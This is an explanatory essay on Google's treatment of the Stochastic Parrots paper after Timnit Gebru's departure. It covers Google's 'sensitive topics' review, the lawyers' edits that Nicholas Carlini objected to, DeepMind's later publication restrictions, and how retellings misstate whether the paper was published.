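The dispute over Gebru's departure drew early attention to the paper, which Mitchell had expected people to find boring. Gebru tweeted on December 2, 2020 that Google had fired her. Over the next week, Tech Brew reports, search traffic for "large language models" went "from zero to 100 (literally)". The figures appear to use the Google Trends scale, where 100 marks the peak in the chosen period and zero means too few searches to register. They show a sharp rise in interest, but the number of searches may still have been small.

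The press coverage is better evidence. The first two articles on Bender's list date from December 3 and 4, about three months before ACM published the paper. Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed an open letter supporting Gebru, according to a Reuters story carried by BusinessLIVE, *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021). Very few computer science conference papers get anything like that attention, let alone before publication.

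None of this can show how the paper would have done without the dispute. That would require comparing it with a similar paper that had an equally catchy phrase in its title but whose authors had not fallen out with their employer. The subject also became far more important after publication, when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and millions of people who had never heard of language models began using one.

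People kept returning to the paper because of later events. In March 2023 the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded after leaving Google, held an event at which the listed authors and guests looked back on it. DAIR's announcement, *Stochastic Parrots Day* (2023), cited an engineer's claim that chatbots were sentient and the exploitation of workers who filtered hateful content. The dispute probably brought the paper a lot of early attention, and the spread of chatbots probably brought much of the rest, but citation totals don't show how much each contributed.

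### "Sensitive topics"

Google could not stop the Stochastic Parrots paper, partly because two of its authors worked elsewhere. Papers written mainly inside Google are a better test of what its internal review could suppress. In December 2020, three weeks after Gebru's exit, Dave and Dastin reported that Google had asked researchers on at least three papers not to portray its technology negatively.

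Dave and Dastin also described Google's list of "sensitive topics" that required extra review. It had dozens of entries, including China, Israel, the oil industry, COVID-19, religion, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's services. Google justified the policy on an internal web page, saying that "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". Dave and Dastin could not determine whether the Stochastic Parrots paper had gone through this review.

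The first of the three papers was about recommendation systems, the software that chooses what YouTube and similar services show each user. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", adding that they need not "hide from the real challenges". The authors then removed every reference to Google products. The draft had raised "concerns" that such systems could promote disinformation and discriminatory results and offer too little variety. The published version, *What are you optimizing for?*, instead says that the systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". It does not credit the Google researchers, and Dave and Dastin could not find out why.

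The change to the second paper, on using AI to understand a foreign language, was smaller. According to one source, company reviewers asked the authors to soften a reference to mistakes by Google Translate. The published version says the researchers had to "review and fix inaccurate translations", so a careful reader can still tell that the product made errors.

The third paper was about language models that reproduce private or copyrighted text from their training data, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. Its authors and Google's reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails. A draft explained how such leaks might infringe copyright or break European privacy law, but the authors removed that explanation.

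All three papers came out, so Google did not suppress them outright. But in at least the first case, the published text had most of the criticism removed, a change Google never got from the Stochastic Parrots authors. Mitchell, who was still at Google, told the reporters that blocking papers on grounds unrelated to good peer review would be "a serious problem of censorship".

Google declined to comment on the story. In his statement earlier that month, Dean had said that the company's researchers published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the past year and that he was working to improve the review process. The three altered papers are a small share of that total, but the reporters could find only the cases people told them about, and a paper that Google blocked entirely would have left no published version to compare with the draft.

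### Carlini's complaint

BusinessLIVE reported that on February 8, 2021, Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher and co-author of the third paper, sent hundreds of colleagues a 1,200-word email about what he called "deeply insidious" edits by company lawyers. When a lawyer makes researchers sound nicer about something they find worrying, he wrote, "this is very much Big Brother stepping in." The lawyers had required the authors to change "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks". They had also required them to delete references to Google technology, the words "breach" and "sensitive", and the finding that a model had leaked copyrighted content.

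Google denied that its lawyers had tried to control the paper's tone. It said it had no problem with the subject, and that the lawyers had edited the paper thoroughly because the authors had used some legal terms inaccurately.

That is a plausible reason for some of the edits. "Breach" has a legal meaning, and a company lawyer could reasonably object to researchers deciding what infringes copyright. But there is no obvious legal inaccuracy in "concerns". Replacing "dangers" with "risks" also changes the tone, and would have altered the title of the Stochastic Parrots paper.

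Google did publish the main finding under its own name, in a December 15, 2020 blog post by Carlini (2020), *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models*. The post explained that models can leak details of their training data. Its title uses "considerations", the word the lawyers preferred, but Carlini still wrote in the text that leaks "may be a concern for all large language models". If Google was policing the word "concern", it did so inconsistently.

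### What Google changed in 2021

Google's research executives held a staff meeting on February 19, 2021, the day the company fired Mitchell, and Reuters heard a recording of it. Dean told the staff the sensitive topics review "is and was confusing" and that he had asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules. Ghahramani said Google needed to be comfortable with the discomfort of self-critical research.

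Maggie Johnson, the research division's chief operating officer, announced that Google would introduce a questionnaire everywhere by the end of June to rate a project's risk and help researchers through the reviews. Teams were already trying it out, and she said most papers would need no extra vetting. Google also put Marian Croak, the executive who had asked Gebru for a copy of the paper the previous autumn, in charge of ten teams working on subjects such as racial bias in algorithms, and hired consultants to audit the division for racial equity. Google declined to comment on the meeting, so the recording is the main source for what the executives promised.

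At the same meeting, Dean said he welcomed research on the environmental impact of technology, but objected to citing data "off by close to a factor of a hundred" while ignoring better figures. He was evidently talking about the Stochastic Parrots paper's 284-ton carbon estimate, and he was right about the size of the error. But the detailed correction came out only in April, too late for the authors to use. Gebru replied that Google looked bad for being so defensive about a source that its peer institutions had widely cited. That is a fair explanation of why the authors trusted the figure, but the figure was still wrong.

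Mitchell responded to Dean's criticism through a lawyer, who said her name had come off the paper because of a company order. This account fits the likely explanation of her pseudonym.

In its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update*, Google wrote that after "a prominent researcher left Google", it had updated its research review "to increase consistency and transparency" and appointed human resources specialists to review some sensitive exits. It did not name Gebru, and by writing "left" it avoided saying whether it had fired her. Consistency and transparency were close to what she had asked for in her email of December 1.

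### Publication rules since 2025

In 2023 Google merged Gebru's old lab, Google Brain, with DeepMind. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the combined lab had made it harder for researchers to publish. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation* (2025) notes that the newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy.

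Under the new rules, the lab held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one current researcher: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now". Google had published the transformer design in 2017.

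The main reason seems to have been to keep useful research from rivals such as OpenAI, whereas in 2020 Google had worried about criticism of its own products. The two motives can overlap. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said the lab had held back work showing Google's models performing worse than others. They said it had also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which is harder to explain as simple self-protection.

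These restrictions could keep research from the public more effectively than Google's November 2020 order did. By the time Google told the Stochastic Parrots authors to withdraw their paper, they had already submitted it to a conference and shared it with colleagues at a university. If a lab holds back a paper before anyone outside has seen it, outsiders may never learn it exists.

A dispute in November 2026 concerned what DeepMind's employees may say about the company, rather than how it reviews papers. Many had signed contracts that forbade them to disparage it. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, summarizes a Washington Post report that dozens of employees in London had joined an internal discussion of the clause and that some compared it to Orwell's *1984*. It isn't clear that Google could enforce the clause, but one employee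 thought it was meant "to basically intimidate people". Google replied that it does not enforce the clause against former employees and that new hires now sign different terms, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Researchers also want it to change the old contracts.

### How the story is told

Hardly anyone writes outright that the Stochastic Parrots paper was never published, since a web search finds it in seconds. The mistaken impression that it wasn't comes mostly from accounts that use a misleading word or end before the paper's publication.

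One article from June 2026 calls the paper "unpublished" but links to it. Another account says the authors published it "alternatively" at a conference, as if they had gone there after Google turned them down, but they had submitted it to that conference before Google objected.

Other accounts are accurate but leave out what happened to the paper. Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), which introduces an interview with Gebru from August, describes her as "fired in 2020 for writing a paper" on the costs and racism of large language models. *When you talk about these systems as conscious, you’re actually doing marketing* is a little more careful. It says Google fired her "after co-authoring" the paper and gives the title, so readers can easily find it. Prometheus Root's profile of Gebru does mention Google's order, but describes it as a demand that she retract the paper or remove "her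 name", when it covered the names of all five Google employees on the paper.

"Fired for writing a paper" also makes the cause sound simpler than it was, since Google objected to Gebru's email to colleagues as well. In her social media profile, she gives two reasons for the firing: "writing about the dangers of large language models" and drawing attention to discrimination at work. She links to WIRED's long article from June 2021, which does cover what happened next.

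Short versions can also pick up new errors as people repeat them. In a June 2026 online discussion of an article titled *The LLM warnings Google fired Timnit Gebru over have all come true*, a commenter quoted its list of five warnings. The fifth was that language models would concentrate cultural power in a few rich companies, and the article's author called it "the one Google cared about most". Google's known objections were about other things, such as the paper's treatment of energy use and bias. Another commenter looked up the original paper and wasn't sure that it had "aged especially well".

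Gebru's memoir, *Deep Unlearning*, is due on February 16, 2027. In its description of the book, Simon & Schuster says that Google fired her "for raising the alarm about bias" and does not mention the paper.

Much of the confusion comes from early reports that were correct when published. On December 9, 2020, Fortune wrote that Google had asked Gebru to withdraw a paper, and that her departure had raised questions about whether the company was trying to conceal ethical concerns. The conference had not yet accepted the paper, so Fortune could not report its publication. People who rely on those early articles, which are still online, repeat that Google ordered the paper withdrawn but don't learn that the authors ignored the order.

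Even later reports could leave a hurried reader thinking the paper was not public. In the Reuters story of February 2021, the reporters first say that Google "rejected" the women's work, then refer to Gebru's "refusal to retract a paper". They mention only near the end that a version of the paper had been online since January.
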